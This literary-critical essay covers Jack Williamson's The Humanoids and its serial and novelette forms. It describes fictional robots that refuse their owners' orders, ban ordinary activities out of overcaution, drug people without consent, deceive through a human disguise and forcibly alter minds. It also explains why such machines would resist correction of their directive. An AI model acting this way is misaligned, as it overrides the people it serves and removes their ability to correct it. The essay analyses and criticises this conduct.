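# Jack Williamson's The Humanoids and its serial "...And Searching Mind"

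## How the story was written and what happens in it

*The Humanoids* is a 1949 science fiction novel by the American writer Jack Williamson about identical black robots, the humanoids, whose built-in rule commands them to serve people and keep them from harm. They follow the rule so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do. The story grew out of "With Folded Hands", a shorter work Williamson published in 1947, and first ran in 1948 as a three-part magazine serial called "...And Searching Mind". The critic Damon Knight called the novel "one of the most important science-fantasy books of its decade", a line that still appears in the publisher's description quoted in Schlock Value's *The Humanoids* (2021), a blog review.

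Williamson (1908–2006) came from Arizona and grew up on an isolated farm in New Mexico, according to the short biography in Hachette's *The Humanoids*. He had six years of schooling when he sold his first story in 1928. He wrote science fiction into old age, with a break in middle life to earn a doctorate in English and teach. The Science Fiction Writers of America named him its second Grand Master, after Robert Heinlein.

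### Where the idea came from

Williamson gave his fullest account of the story's origin in the critic Larry McCaffery's *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991). He wrote "With Folded Hands" just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made it easy to believe that well-intentioned inventions could end in disaster. The immediate source was a fragment he had put aside, about an astronaut whose robot companion could stand gravity and extremes of temperature that the man could not. Looking at the fragment, he saw how inferior people were to machines in many ways, and he wrote in his notes that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive". He usually needed an abstract idea before he could find the characters and plot.

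Williamson thought of a second explanation only much later. He spent his first three years on a ranch high in the Sierra Madre in Sonora, Mexico, in a house with curtains for doors and a mud floor where scorpions crawled. His mother feared scorpions, kidnappers, mountain lions and bears, and she kept him too long in a crib his father had built, when he needed to get out and crawl. He told McCaffery that this left him with "a deep seated distrust of benevolent protection", and that he resented being overprotected by people he could not hate because he loved them.

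Williamson gave this explanation in hindsight, after two years in psychoanalysis and while still calling himself a Freudian, so it deserves some caution as evidence of what he had in mind in 1947. But it does account for why his robots are gentle and work exactly as their maker designed them. The bomb doesn't explain that, because a story about dangerous inventions could have had robots that were cruel or broke down.

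### "With Folded Hands"

The story was the first of two novelettes in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction, then the leading magazine in the field. Its hero, Underhill, sells "mechanicals", simple robots for menial jobs, in the small town of Two Rivers. He finds a rival shop staffed by sleek black humanoids, who offer their services for free. At home, his wife has taken in a lodger, an old man named Sledge. Within days the humanoids are replacing policemen and bank tellers, and they put Underhill out of business. Soon they watch over everything anyone does and forbid whatever might be dangerous. They perform brain surgery on people who resist, which leaves them content. Sledge turns out to be the humanoids' inventor, and he is on the run from them. He and Underhill aim a beam at the machine that controls the humanoids, on the distant planet Wing IV, but the attempt fails. The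 humanoids operate on Sledge, who comes back happy and with no memory of his past, and they drive Underhill home to sit with folded hands.

Williamson called the novelette his favourite among his works and said it had come out exactly as he wanted. The longer book is partly a sequel and partly a second attempt at the same plot. It keeps the humanoids, their rule, Wing IV, the inventor's remorse and a failed attack on the central machine. A physicist who builds weapons for a government replaces the small-town salesman, and the action moves to another planet, where the humanoids arrive in the middle of an arms race. The inventor, called Sledge in the novelette, is now Mansfield (Dr. Warren Mansfield in full, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*), and Williamson doesn't explain the change. The largest addition is a band of rebels with psychic powers, a subject that John W. Campbell,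 the editor of *Astounding*, had urged him to explore.

### The serial, the book and the later editions

*Astounding* serialized "...And Searching Mind" in March, April and May 1948. Simon and Schuster published it in hardback as *The Humanoids* in 1949. The bibliography in Author Wars' *The Humanoids* lists a French edition in 1950, an Italian one in 1955, and Japanese and Spanish versions in the 1960s. A cheap reprint came out in 1954 as number 21 in the Galaxy Science Fiction Novels series.

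For three decades the novel and the novelette were published separately. Groff Conklin included "With Folded Hands" in the anthology *A Treasury of Science Fiction* in March 1948, the same month the serial began. In 1980 Avon published the novel and the 1947 story together in an expanded paperback of *The Humanoids*, with an introduction by Williamson and an afterword called "Me and My Humanoids". The 1996 St. Martin's edition also includes the story. Haffner Press published the magazine version in hardcover in 2010, which Tell Tale Books' *With Folded Hands* lists under the joint title *With Folded Hands ... And Searching Mind*.

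That joint title restores a link hidden by the book's new name. The two magazine titles form a single phrase, in which the hands are idle and the mind goes on searching. A blurb on the first page of the serial, in the March issue from the magazine's publisher, Street & Smith (1948), makes the same connection. According to the blurb, the robots had stopped all human striving and left man with folded hands, which was "precisely what man needed—though he hated it!" Campbell, the magazine's editor, probably wrote the line. Subscribers in 1948 therefore began the story knowing that the humanoids might be in the right, a hint that readers of the book don't get from the title *The Humanoids*.

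The most obvious difference within the text is the names. The serial's hero is Dr. Claypool, and the child who comes looking for him is Dawn Hall. In the novel they are Dr. Clay Forester and Jane Carter, though their roles are the same, and "Clay" looks like a remnant of the older surname. Williamson kept other names. In both versions the observatory is Starmont, the hero's wife is Ruth, the young man in the computing section is Frank Ironsmith, and the child's protector is a red-bearded Mr. White.

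The serial opens at the observatory gate. Dawn, about nine years old, barefoot and in a cheap yellow dress, asks a sergeant to let her see the director. She has a card for him and will show it to nobody else. The nearest settlement is twenty miles away across the desert, and the sergeant can see no vehicle. She explains that the police had shut her up in a dark house with iron windows until Mr. White and his friends took her out "through the walls". She starts to say that Mr. White is teaching her "tele—" but stops herself.

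The sergeant sends for Ironsmith instead, and gossips about him while waiting. Six years earlier Ironsmith was a clerk in the computing section, where the expensive new calculating machines kept making errors. The manufacturer sent an expert, Ruth, who found nothing wrong with the machines and told Claypool to replace the staff with Ironsmith. He was soon doing six times as much work as the whole staff had done, without seeming to try. He and Ruth went out together, but then she married Claypool, who was older, rich and famous. The sergeant remarks three times that Ironsmith will never amount to much. The narrator has also mentioned that Einstein, long ago on the "far mother world", was once a patent office clerk, which gives the reader good reason to watch Ironsmith. In the novel he does become the hero's rival. He takes the humanoids' side, and Ruth leaves her husband for him.

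### Wing IV and the machine that runs the humanoids

The story takes place many thousands of years from now, after people have settled planets across much of the galaxy and whole civilizations have come and gone. Mansfield discovered rhodomagnetics on Wing IV. Ordinary magnetism is associated with iron, cobalt and nickel, and Williamson imagined a related force associated with rhodium, palladium and silver, which are neighbors in the next row of the periodic table. This force acts without delay across the distances between stars, which allows instant communication. It also makes possible weapons that can destroy a planet. The people of Wing IV used such weapons in a war that killed most of them.

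Mansfield blamed himself, and he used the same science to build the humanoids, which were meant to prevent another war. He gave them the Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men From Harm". In the 1947 story, the inventor also makes them tamper-proof so that nobody can misuse them. This causes most of the later trouble, because even the inventor can't alter them.

In *The Humanoids* (Williamson, 1949), one of the humanoids explains their design in a speech when they arrive. Rhodomagnetic beams connect every unit to a central relay grid on Wing IV. The grid does the thinking, and the robots that people meet are only "the limbs and the sense organs" of that one mechanical brain. The speaker says the brain does not sleep, err or forget, and is aware of everything that happens on many thousands of worlds. Smashing a humanoid therefore achieves about as much as cutting off a fingertip.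 Anyone who wants to change how the humanoids behave has to reach the grid, which is many light-years away on a planet the humanoids control completely, so both the novelette and the novel lead to an attack on Wing IV.

From there the humanoids spread from planet to planet. They look for worlds whose technology has grown dangerous enough to destroy them, and send agents ahead in disguise.

### From Starmont to the resistance

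Forester's world is such a place, a democracy in a cold war with the Triplanet Powers, a totalitarian bloc of nearby planets that has acquired the democracy's technology. The reviewer Ryan F, in *The Humanoids* (2012), reads one of Williamson's sentences as a comment on the real Cold War, then just beginning: "the democratic republic was already sacrificing democracy as it armed itself desperately."

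Starmont was an astronomical observatory until the light of a supernova set off the research that turned it into an arsenal. Forester, trained for patient work in pure science, now runs a fortress with searchlights and four guard towers, where only he and six technicians may enter the inner fence. He has ulcers and hardly sees his wife, Ruth. In one scene he breaks off breakfast and wants to make some tender gesture to her, but hurries away to the laboratory without making it.

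The official work at Starmont is Project Lookout. Its detector tubes sweep space for neutrinos, particles that pass through any shielding, because a weapons test on an enemy planet would release a burst of them. Each neutrino that crosses the tubes leaves a mark on a turning drum and shows the direction it came from. Early in the novel, an assistant points out a peak on the trace, and Forester finds three more of nearly the same height at intervals of three and a half hours, exactly the length of a watch in the Triplanet fleets. He cannot tell whether the enemy is testing something and using the natural neutrinos from the supernova as a screen, or whether the regularity is chance. He reports the pattern, then locks himself in a cloakroom, lifts a mirror and presses a hidden button. This opens the way to Starmont's real secret, Project Thunderbolt, the rhodomagnetic weapon he is building for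 use against the Triplanet Powers.

A ragged child named Jane Carter then appears. She knows more about Forester than she should, and she vanishes from a guarded mountain top. She brings a message from Mark White, a huge man with a red beard and a mane of red hair, who knows what the humanoids are and that they are coming.

The humanoids arrive at a meeting of the planet's leaders, which Forester attends. The old president has relied for years on a military aide, Major Steel. In front of the cabinet, Steel throws off his disguise, revealing a slim, sexless humanoid with shining black skin and steel-coloured eyes. Its serial number and the Prime Directive are branded in yellow on its breast. The scene is close to comedy. The defence minister protests that the law protects workers from competition by such machines and that elections are coming. The humanoid assures him that he need not fear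 the labour vote, since there will be no more labour and so no labouring class. The chief of staff, an old general, shouts for someone to seize the machine, then knocks over a pitcher of water. The humanoid rights it before the water can spill and holds a glass to his lips. It then moves the pitcher and the glass out of his reach, which is a fair sample of what life under the humanoids will be like.

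The terms require both the planet and the Triplanet Powers to open their spaceports to ships from Wing IV, which are already close. Humanoid agents, who have been preparing on all these worlds for ten years, will monitor communications and inspect military bases. On an agreed date, each side will hand over its weapons. This will prevent the war Forester has dreaded, but his life's work is also over, because the humanoids judge his research too dangerous to continue.

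White's followers hide in the ruined lighthouse at Dragonrock, where Forester and Ironsmith go to hear him. The followers are a handful of misfits with what the novel calls psychophysical powers, mental abilities that the humanoids lack. Jane can teleport, Lucky Ford moves objects by thought, Ash Overstreet sees distant things, and Graystone the Great reads minds. Forester, a sceptical physicist, wants little to do with them at first. He commits to their cause when Ruth complains of boredom in the palatial house the humanoids have provided and they respond by giving her euphoride, a drug that makes her happy by taking away her memory and her will. Forester escapes to join White's group, now sheltering in a deep cavern that only a teleporter can enter, and plans with them to reach Wing IV and rewrite the Prime Directive. The attempt fails, the humanoids alter his mind, and he wakes thirty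 years later with no wish to resist them.

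## The case against the humanoids: protection that leaves people nothing to do

Forester turns against the humanoids because of what they do under a rule that sounds harmless. The rule first appeared in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction, as an advertising slogan. Underhill, who sells rival robots, reads it in glowing letters in a shop window, below the words "The Perfect Mechanicals". According to the slogan, the machines will obey people and keep them from harm. It doesn't specify what they should do when an order might lead to harm, so the humanoids decide that for themselves.

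### How the rule works in practice

The serial's first instalment, in Astounding (1948), follows the hero (Claypool here, Forester in the novel) home to Starmont after the takeover. A villa stands where his great telescope used to be. The telescope had cost him most of his private fortune, and he had hoped to spend his last years using it to explore the outer galaxies. "I want it put back," he says. The machine beside him has a promise to obey branded on its breast, but it replies that this will be impossible because such equipment is too dangerous for him. Later he says that he is going for a walk and wants no service, and it tells him that he must have company. The humanoids put guarding him ahead of obeying him, but they comply at once when they see no danger, as when he asks for a room to rest in or to see Ironsmith.

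The humanoids also decide what counts as danger. When Claypool says he will soon be happy and doesn't need their drug, the humanoid answers, "That decision is our responsibility," though it promises to help him find happiness without the drug.

Nor is any risk too small to matter. The brand mentions only harm, but a humanoid tells Claypool that its function is to guard him "from every harm, at every instant". Since almost everything people do could hurt them somehow, the list of forbidden things grows quickly. Claypool meets these within a day:

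| What he may not do | The humanoids' reason | What he gets instead |
|---|---|---|
| Fly in his old aircraft | It is too dangerous for human use | A craft with no visible controls, flown by a humanoid |
| Use the telescope | Heavy instruments, broken glass, electric currents, flammable film, poisonous chemicals | A villa on the same spot |
| Do scientific research | Knowledge seldom makes people happy, and people often use science to destroy | A suggestion that he take up chess |
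| Smoke a cigar | Fire is dangerous in his hands, and tobacco has begun to harm his health | Nothing |
| Walk alone | He might come to harm at any moment | A humanoid half a step behind his elbow |

He does not even control the doors. The new craft has no handle a man could work, and hidden relays open the villa's sliding panels.

Most of the reasons in the table are sound but incomplete. Photographic chemicals are poisonous, and Claypool, who lives on coffee and antacids, admits that he may have been smoking too much. But the humanoids consider only the harm an activity might do and ignore its value to the person doing it. Williamson considered both harm and benefit when he talked to McCaffery about technology in general. He said that people who learned to make fire burned down forests, and people who learned to plough devastated the land, but each advance also allowed more people to live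 and brought them more comfort.

The humanoids' overcaution becomes much worse because they treat unhappiness as a harm too. In the novel, the first humanoid tells the cabinet that war, poverty, toil and crime are all "causes of unhappiness and pain", and that the machines will remove them. Since toil is on the list, work itself has become something to cure. In the serial, a humanoid tells Claypool that its function under the Prime Directive is "to cure the unhappiness of men". The directive doesn't mention happiness, but once the machines interpret it this way, they have to treat the misery that their own prohibitions cause, which they do with a drug.

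### What happens to Ruth

In the novel, Ruth's only complaint before the humanoids drug her is boredom. The story is different and more detailed in the Astounding serial. There Ruth, a former calculating-machine expert, took a job in the observatory's business office a couple of years before the takeover. The sergeant at the gate guesses that she did it to kill time because her husband was always too busy for her. She later tells the humanoids that she loved the work because she did it for him.

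Then the humanoids close the observatory. For a while Ruth helps them plan the villa and picks out murals of a village spring festival that she thinks her husband will like. But a humanoid watching in her bedroom at night sees her crying. She tells it that she is afraid of growing old and losing her looks, and that she dreads her husband's return. It gives her euphoride. When Claypool asks whether she wanted the drug, the humanoid says, "No request was necessary."

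He finds her sitting on the floor of a toy room, her dark hair bleached blond, building a tower of soft plastic blocks. She asks who he is. With an effort she remembers his name, Webb, and reaches out to him, but the movement knocks over the tower. The humanoid gathers the blocks, and she forgets him and starts building again.

This is a success by the humanoids' standards. Ruth is no longer afraid, and the machine explains that euphoride stops the wear of stress and triples the human lifespan. It insists that the drug has not injured her mind but only shields her from her memories, and that "forgetfulness is the key to human happiness". It does not consider her marriage or her skill with machines. A doctor who judged patients only by their distress and life expectancy would have to agree with the humanoid, which is a good reason to consider other things as well.

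Claypool orders the machine to bring her back. It replies that if the situation distresses him too much, he may need euphoride as well. This is the most frightening moment in these chapters, because it means nobody can safely object. The humanoids treat protest as a symptom, and a stronger protest gives them more reason to drug the person. Claypool swings a fist at the machine, which tilts its head out of the way, catches him before he can fall, and does not punish him. He apologises, says he only needs time to think, and from then on has to hide what he feels. When a humanoid mentions Ruth's choice of murals, he blows his nose to cover his tears. The six technicians of his secret weapons project seemed unhappy about leaving, so the humanoids drugged them all, and they no longer remember the project.

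Some of Ruth's unhappiness predated the humanoids. She had feared aging for many years, and Claypool's first response, "I left her happy enough", suggests how little he had noticed. Forester, his counterpart in the novel, is no better. Williamson writes that he could not abandon his project however bad his ulcers got. A machine at least asked Ruth why she was crying, which her husband had not done. But she had already found a remedy in her job, and the humanoids took it away before they diagnosed her.

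### Would a better rule have helped?

Perhaps the trouble is just that the Prime Directive is badly worded. White's rebels seem to think so, since they plan to rewrite it and leave the humanoids running.

If the humanoids had put obedience first, Claypool would have kept his telescope, but any general could also have ordered them to fight, and Mansfield built them after a war to prevent that. If they had counted only bodily injury as harm, Ruth would have kept her memory, but Claypool would still have lost his aircraft, telescope and cigar, because the humanoids justify those bans mainly by the danger to his body.

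A rule requiring consent looks more promising, but to protect people it would have to let them change their minds later, because the humanoids are very good at obtaining consent. In the serial, the whole planet votes on their terms after sixty days. Labour leaders fear unemployment, religious bodies worry that the machines will leave too little room for God, and bureaucrats dislike the idea of a society without regimentation. But the humanoids open offices in every ward and village and promise every man a palace, and hardly anyone votes against them. Before they landed, Claypool had sensibly urged the president to send a commission to a planet where they were already established, but the president let them land without one. People therefore vote on a promise and learn the details afterwards, when the humanoids will not let them change their minds.

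Ironsmith's case also suggests that the directive's wording is only part of the problem. Claypool sees him riding his old bicycle alone, with no hands on the handlebars, while he holds a lighter to his pipe. The two humanoids escorting Claypool do not object, and Claypool is so shocked that for a while he takes Ironsmith for a machine in disguise. Ironsmith has his own reasons for trusting the humanoids, but the same directive that leaves him free keeps another man from lighting a cigar. The bans must depend on what the humanoids think of the person as well as on what the rule says, and Claypool has no way to appeal against their opinion of him. New wording could have prevented particular injuries, including Ruth's, but the humanoids would still have been the only judges of what it meant.

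This would matter less if people could correct the rule after seeing it go wrong. Mansfield prevented that by making the humanoids tamper-proof, but their duty to guard people would lead them to resist correction anyway. If the directive keeps people safe, anyone who weakens it puts people in danger, and the humanoids must stop them. The humanoids can reach this conclusion without any wish to survive or rule.

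No humanoid gives Claypool the whole argument when he comes home, but what they tell him supports it. One refuses to give him the equation behind its aircraft because people have often used science for purposes "contrary to the Prime Directive". Another defends the ban on research by mentioning "foolish men" who attacked Wing IV with illicit devices. A picture in the villa shows a ruined city on a dead world, and the humanoid says the city's builders "died for want of the Prime Directive". A machine that believes this will see an attempt to repeal the directive as attempted mass killing.

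Readers would be right to be suspicious of Claypool. Three of his missiles, hidden under Starmont, are set for Wing IV, and after seeing Ruth he starts planning how to reach the firing button. His reasons are strong. He thinks the humanoids will reduce the whole human race to a "passive, prenatal existence", which describes Ruth, playing with blocks, fairly well. But when he looks at the picture of the dead world, he decides that its people were lucky, because a clean death is better than being buried alive under the directive. That is hard to accept, if only because living people might still win back some freedom.

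### What Williamson thought the story was about

In his working note about a "perfectly destructive" machine, Williamson places the fault in the machine's perfection and doesn't mention any error in its instructions. Claypool similarly calls the humanoid a mechanical god "created too perfect by imperfect man". Williamson told McCaffery that the suspicions he formed in his childhood crib became "the governing emotional principle" of both the novelette and the novel.

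Williamson also thought the humanoids stood for more than machines. In an October 1983 interview with Tibbetts, in *Wonder's Child*, he called them "a sort of metaphor for society", which he said limits the individual more and more as technology comes to drive it. He saw a danger of "complete mental and physical stagnation" and said the story was about something he believed was really happening. McCaffery suggested that the humanoids could represent any protection that becomes a restriction, including seat belts and urine tests, and Williamson agreed.

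Human guards confine Forester for his own protection before any humanoid takes off its disguise. The Security Police guard him so efficiently that it annoys him, and Williamson calls the laboratory "his fortress and his prison". Forester puts up with this because he believes that enemy agents want to murder him, and the humanoids will offer everyone the same bargain of safety in exchange for freedom.

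As a picture of society, though, the humanoids are an extreme case. Voters can repeal a seat-belt law, and a child eventually gets out of the crib. Williamson also thought people needed some restraint. He told McCaffery that he was an individualist and had always been suspicious of social control, but that people are born "naked, screaming animals" and need society to civilise them. He said total freedom could be as destructive as total control, to the individual and perhaps to the whole species. He believed that humans inherit aggressive instincts and that, with nuclear weapons, those instincts could end evolution altogether. He even thought that Western countries had exaggerated individual freedom and that, to his regret, the future probably belonged to societies like China's.

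He made these remarks nearly forty years after writing the story, so they aren't conclusive evidence of what he meant in the 1940s. But they fit a book in which the humanoids arrive in time to stop a war, and they make it hard to read the novel as an argument for leaving people entirely alone.

Second-hand reports suggest that some people working on artificial intelligence took an interest in the book. The science fiction writer Frederik Pohl, who introduced the 1978 collection *The Best of Jack Williamson* (reviewed in Black Gate's *Unbearable Utopias and Harrowing Adventures on Alien Planets*), passed on praise from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Williamson's 1980 sequel, *The Humanoid Touch*, includes a claim that the novel was taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Minsky worked. Neither report is good evidence that the novel influenced the research,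 since Pohl was relaying another man's opinion and anyone promoting a sequel has an obvious reason to make the earlier book look important.

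## The psychophysical powers and the case for the humanoids

"With Folded Hands" contains no psychic powers. Williamson added them to the sequel after a suggestion from Campbell. He told McCaffery that he wrote the novelette without consulting Campbell, who liked it and bought it. He told Tibbetts that Campbell then asked for a sequel and suggested that he look into the work of J. B. Rhine, who was running experiments on extrasensory perception (ESP) at Duke University. Williamson read a couple of Rhine's books, and "for a few days" he half believed that such powers might be real and have practical uses.

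Rhine's best-known test used a pack of 25 cards, five each of a star, a circle, a cross, a square and a set of wavy lines. The subject tried to name each card without seeing it. Guessing gets five right on average, and Rhine reported people who did clearly better over thousands of guesses. He also tested whether people could influence the fall of dice. Critics pointed out that subjects in the card tests could sometimes make out the symbols through the card or pick up hints from the experimenter, and high scores mostly disappeared when researchers prevented this. Few psychologists now accept the card results as evidence of ESP.

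Broderick, in *Psi and Science Fiction* (2020), is friendlier to the subject. He points to Star Gate, an American military programme that tried to use clairvoyance for spying until the CIA closed it in 1995. Outside reviewers reported a statistically significant "anomaly" in its laboratory work but found no evidence that it would help gather intelligence.

Campbell had taken the card test as a student at Duke, though he cared more about putting psychic powers to work than about card scores. In a 1953 letter to Rhine, which Broderick quotes at length, he argued that physicists were better placed than psychologists to discover how the powers worked. He said he published stories about them because a reader has to accept the powers for a while to enjoy such a story, and "never again can he be wholly opposed to the idea". Campbell wrote this five years after the serial, so it is weak evidence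 of what he wanted from Williamson in 1947. But the novel suits his purpose well, since its hero is a sceptical physicist who comes to believe in the powers and works out the science behind them. In 1951 Williamson coined the word "psionics", for psychic powers treated as a kind of engineering, in a story for *Astounding* called "The Greatest Invention", and Campbell adopted the word.

### The powers and their physics

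Three of the powers in White's group resemble things Rhine tested. Ash Overstreet's clairvoyance and Graystone's mind reading are abilities the card tests were supposed to detect, and Lucky Ford's ability to move objects is a stronger version of influencing dice. Jane Carter's teleportation has no counterpart in Rhine's card and dice tests, but it appears in the books of Charles Fort, who collected reports of strange events such as fish falling from the sky. Campbell also read Fort with interest.

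Forester eventually explains all these powers by platinomagnetics, a third force after magnetism and rhodomagnetics. It goes with platinum, gold and mercury, which stand one row below the rhodomagnetic trio in the periodic table and one column to the right. These metals let Williamson bring in the alchemists, who worked with gold and mercury. Forester comes to think they were right to look for a basic substance underlying all others.

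The philosopher Gotthard Günther, who edited the German edition of the novel, gives the fullest discussion of this invented science in *Kommentar zu "Wing 4" von Jack Williamson* (1952). He advises readers to take the new forces as a parable. He also gives different trios, made up of the elements directly below iron, cobalt and nickel. On his account, platinomagnetics deals with properties of reality that mind and matter share, so an engineer who understands it can work on either.

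This means Forester can learn the powers by understanding them. He finds that he can rearrange matter atom by atom by thought alone, an ability he calls telurgy, and he uses it to make food, air, buildings and machines. The powers were the rebels' one advantage over the humanoids. But if the powers depend on the physics of certain metals, a machine can have them too, and the theory that explains them also shows how to build such a machine.

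### The raid on Wing IV

The rebels need someone who can reach the central machine and someone who knows how to alter it. Jane can make the journey and Forester knows rhodomagnetics, so they go together after long preparation.

They mean to add a clause to the Prime Directive. As Günther quotes it, the humanoids could not serve or defend anyone except at his own command, or restrain anyone against his will, "for men must be free". Anders Monsen, who reviewed the book in 2007 for the libertarian newsletter *Prometheus*, called it an "appeal for freedom, whatever the cost". Mansfield built the humanoids to stop men from firing planet-destroying missiles, but the clause, taken literally, would forbid them to restrain a man who was about to fire one.

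Ironsmith defends the central machine against the attack. An even worse problem for the rebels is the platinum brain, which the humanoids have almost finished and which will give them psychophysical powers of their own. Ironsmith has helped them with it, and it is known as the Ironsmith grid. Günther says that such a mechanical brain surpasses people in practically everything except creative vision, which may be why the humanoids needed a human mathematician. If so, their ban on research looks rather selective, since they tell the hero of the serial that science is too dangerous for him while Ironsmith works on the most powerful invention in the story.

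The humanoids then capture White and the other rebels and alter their minds. Forester and Jane carry on alone, but they no longer hope to amend the directive and instead try to destroy the platinum brain before the humanoids can complete it. They teleport from place to place, and after three narrow misses Forester has to give up. He learns that Ruth, whose mind has recovered from the euphoride, has left him for Ironsmith. He also learns that his new powers don't work for destructive or hateful purposes, and he has been trying to use them for both.

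Williamson told McCaffery that he began the book partly convinced that nothing could ever destroy a perfect machine. The rule about hatred guarantees the result he expected, but it also shifts the blame to Forester. Readers would probably have stayed on Forester's side if he had simply lost to a stronger enemy, but he fails because of something in himself. Forester meets Mansfield only after this failure. Mansfield, now very old but still vigorous, patiently explains why the humanoids are right, whereas the inventor in the 1947 story had tried to destroy them.

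### The argument for the machines

Ironsmith and Mansfield's case comes down to four claims:

1. People now have weapons that can destroy whole planets.
2. People are aggressive by nature, so sooner or later they will use them.
3. Only the humanoids have been able to stop this.
4. Once people are free of hatred, their minds can grow, and the psychophysical powers show how far.

Forester can hardly dispute that the weapons exist, since he has spent years building one. The war on Wing IV shows that people will also use them.

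It is harder to settle whether people are bound to use them. In Williamson's novel, the first humanoid to address the cabinet speaks of the "inevitable cataclysmic breakdowns" of technologies that have grown too large. Nobody can check this for Forester's planet, because the humanoids step in before a war starts. Still, "inevitable" is less of an exaggeration than it sounds. A planet with a one per cent risk of all-out war each year has about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for eighty years, but less than a one per cent chance of avoiding one for five hundred. To survive for long, it has to keep lowering the yearly risk, but Forester's planet is in an arms race.

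Williamson feared what inherited aggression might lead people to do with nuclear weapons. Talking to McCaffery, he cited Robert Ardrey's *African Genesis*, which attacks the belief that human reason will make the world better, and he placed himself nearer to Hobbes than to Rousseau. He expected the cruellest societies to win in the end. So Mansfield's view of human nature is close to the one Williamson described in the 1980s. But Williamson also hoped that people could find healthy ways to express their violent urges, which would let them keep their instincts. He suggested literature as one outlet, while the humanoids offer the hero of the serial chess.

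Good evidence supports the claim that only the humanoids can keep the peace. They end a cold war without a battle, and Williamson accepted in his interview with Tibbetts that they remove the threat of interplanetary war. A treaty might have done the same, but each side would have had to trust the other's inspectors. The humanoids belong to neither side, and they don't tire or take bribes.

However, the humanoids could carry out the inspections and disarmament that end the arms race without drugging anybody or taking away a cigar. Mansfield could reply that dangerous knowledge often looks harmless at first. Starmont's weapons research began with a supernova, whose light, Williamson writes, "had kindled something no man could stop". This is a fair reason to watch a physicist with a telescope, and perhaps to stop some of his research, but not to close the office where Ruth enjoyed her job. The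 danger of war therefore justifies much less control than the humanoids take.

### Would people grow under the humanoids?

The most hopeful argument for the humanoids is that people would become something better. Other writers had already connected psychic powers with peace. Broderick quotes Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), in which a future human species settles its quarrels by telepathy. Stapledon's people can still disagree, but they can examine each other's minds until they find where the disagreement began, and anyone can shut the others out at will. Williamson admired Stapledon but told McCaffery he couldn't document any specific influence. In *The Humanoids*, by contrast, people have to lose their hatred before they can use the powers fully. The humanoids are willing to remove it for them, and Forester has no way to shut them out.

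The evidence that hatred holds people back is Forester's failure on Wing IV, which depends on a rule Williamson made up. Nothing about platinum, gold and mercury explains why a force associated with them should work for a kind man and fail for an angry one. A novelist can't use physics he invented as evidence about real people. Rhine's experiments don't support the claim either, because even if the card scores had held up, they would have shown only that some people could name hidden cards.

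The rule is also a poor test of who is in the right. It blocks Forester, who is angry at machines that took his work and drugged his wife. It wouldn't block a machine that changed his mind against his will, so long as the machine felt no hatred, and the humanoids never hate anyone. With the platinum brain, they will be able to do this to anyone. In a 1959 editorial quoted by Broderick, Campbell predicted that a science of psychic powers would let people "manipulate desire, change attitudes, control emotions", and he offered this as a reason to study the subject.

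A more modest version of the claim doesn't depend on psychic powers. People who no longer fear war or poverty might well become kinder and more curious, and Ironsmith is the novel's best example. He is cheerful and inventive, though, as Monsen notes, he faces none of the restrictions that the humanoids place on other people. Even Ruth's story weakens the charge that the humanoids do permanent damage, since she gets her mind back and makes a new life. But that doesn't excuse what they did to her, and she recovers only when they allow it.

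The reason for Ironsmith's freedom is important because everyone else would presumably like the same terms. Günther argues that Ironsmith accepts what the machines have established and uses his freedom elsewhere, rather than looking for it in a hopeless fight against reason, whereas Forester feels threatened because the machines won't follow his whims. The rule about hatred suggests a simpler explanation, that the humanoids have no need to guard others from Ironsmith or him from himself because he bears no ill will.

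Both explanations fit Ironsmith's character, but neither fits the humanoids' reasons for taking the cigar from the hero of the serial. A calm man who smokes a pipe can still set fire to his bed or get a cough. If the humanoids let Ironsmith take such risks because he is sensible, they accept that a person can be trusted to run his own life, and they owe everyone else a way to earn that trust. They might also treat him well because he helps to build their new brain, as people who give powerful rulers that kind of help often get privileges. His happiness would then be poor evidence of how ordinary people would live.

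### Can anyone trust the machine's judgement?

Even if all four of Ironsmith and Mansfield's claims were true, people would still need a reason to let the humanoids decide everything without appeal. Günther tries to supply one, starting from totalitarian states, which demand that citizens give up even the right to be wrong in their own thoughts. His example is Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, in which interrogators want a prisoner to admit that he should never have risked error by thinking for himself. Günther objects to such states because the dictator or party that decides what is true is only human, but he does not object to the demand itself. If a truth really were beyond dispute, he says, people would have a duty to accept it.

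He thinks a thinking machine could provide such truths. It would break down before it let a contradiction pass, and it couldn't lie, because lying takes a will, which nobody can build into a machine. He compares Forester to a shopkeeper who buys an adding machine and then does all his sums in his head because he doesn't trust it.

The novel itself contradicts part of this. When the humanoid posing as Major Steel reveals itself, it calls the major "a useful fiction, created for your own benefit". The president had good reason to feel deceived, whatever Günther would call it. Consistency is not enough either, because a machine can reason perfectly from a bad premise, and logic can't determine how much added safety would justify losing a telescope. The Prime Directive was also written by a man, Mansfield, who was guilty and frightened. By Günther's own standard, one man's conviction can't bind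 everyone else, and the directive is still Mansfield's conviction after he builds it into a machine.

The shopkeeper also has choices that Forester lacks. He can check the adding machine's answers, sell it if they are wrong, and decide which sums it should do. Forester hears Mansfield out and still disagrees, and the humanoids then change his mind for him.

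## Is the ending a tragedy or a happy one?

Forester rejects Mansfield's arguments, and the humanoids alter his mind anyway. When he wakes thirty years later, his anger is gone and he no longer sees any reason to resist. Mark White, who once led the rebels, joins him and is now just as enthusiastic about the machines. Jane Carter, the ragged child who brought Forester the first warning, is going to the Andromeda galaxy to choose planets where people can settle under the humanoids' care.

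"That ending really knocked me out!" Tibbetts told Williamson. Other readers were less sure what to make of it. Williamson told McCaffery that about fifty newspapers reviewed the novel and that no two reviewers interpreted the ending the same way. That must be an exaggeration, but people still disagree about it. A reader who reviewed the novel on the site Worlds Without End thought that either Forester realizes his hatred was a delusion or the humanoids have brainwashed him, and liked the book better for this ambiguity. Damon Knight's praise, which publishers still quote, is for the novel's importance and doesn't show how he interpreted the ending.

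### The same operation, seen from the inside

"With Folded Hands" also ends with an operation. Sledge wakes up cheerful, with no memory of his past, and readers know that this is horrible because they see it through Underhill, whose mind is still his own. In the novel, Forester himself gets the treatment, and the story stays with him afterwards. If the ending is a tragedy, Forester is no better off than Sledge, but readers no longer have a viewpoint character with an unaltered mind to show them that.

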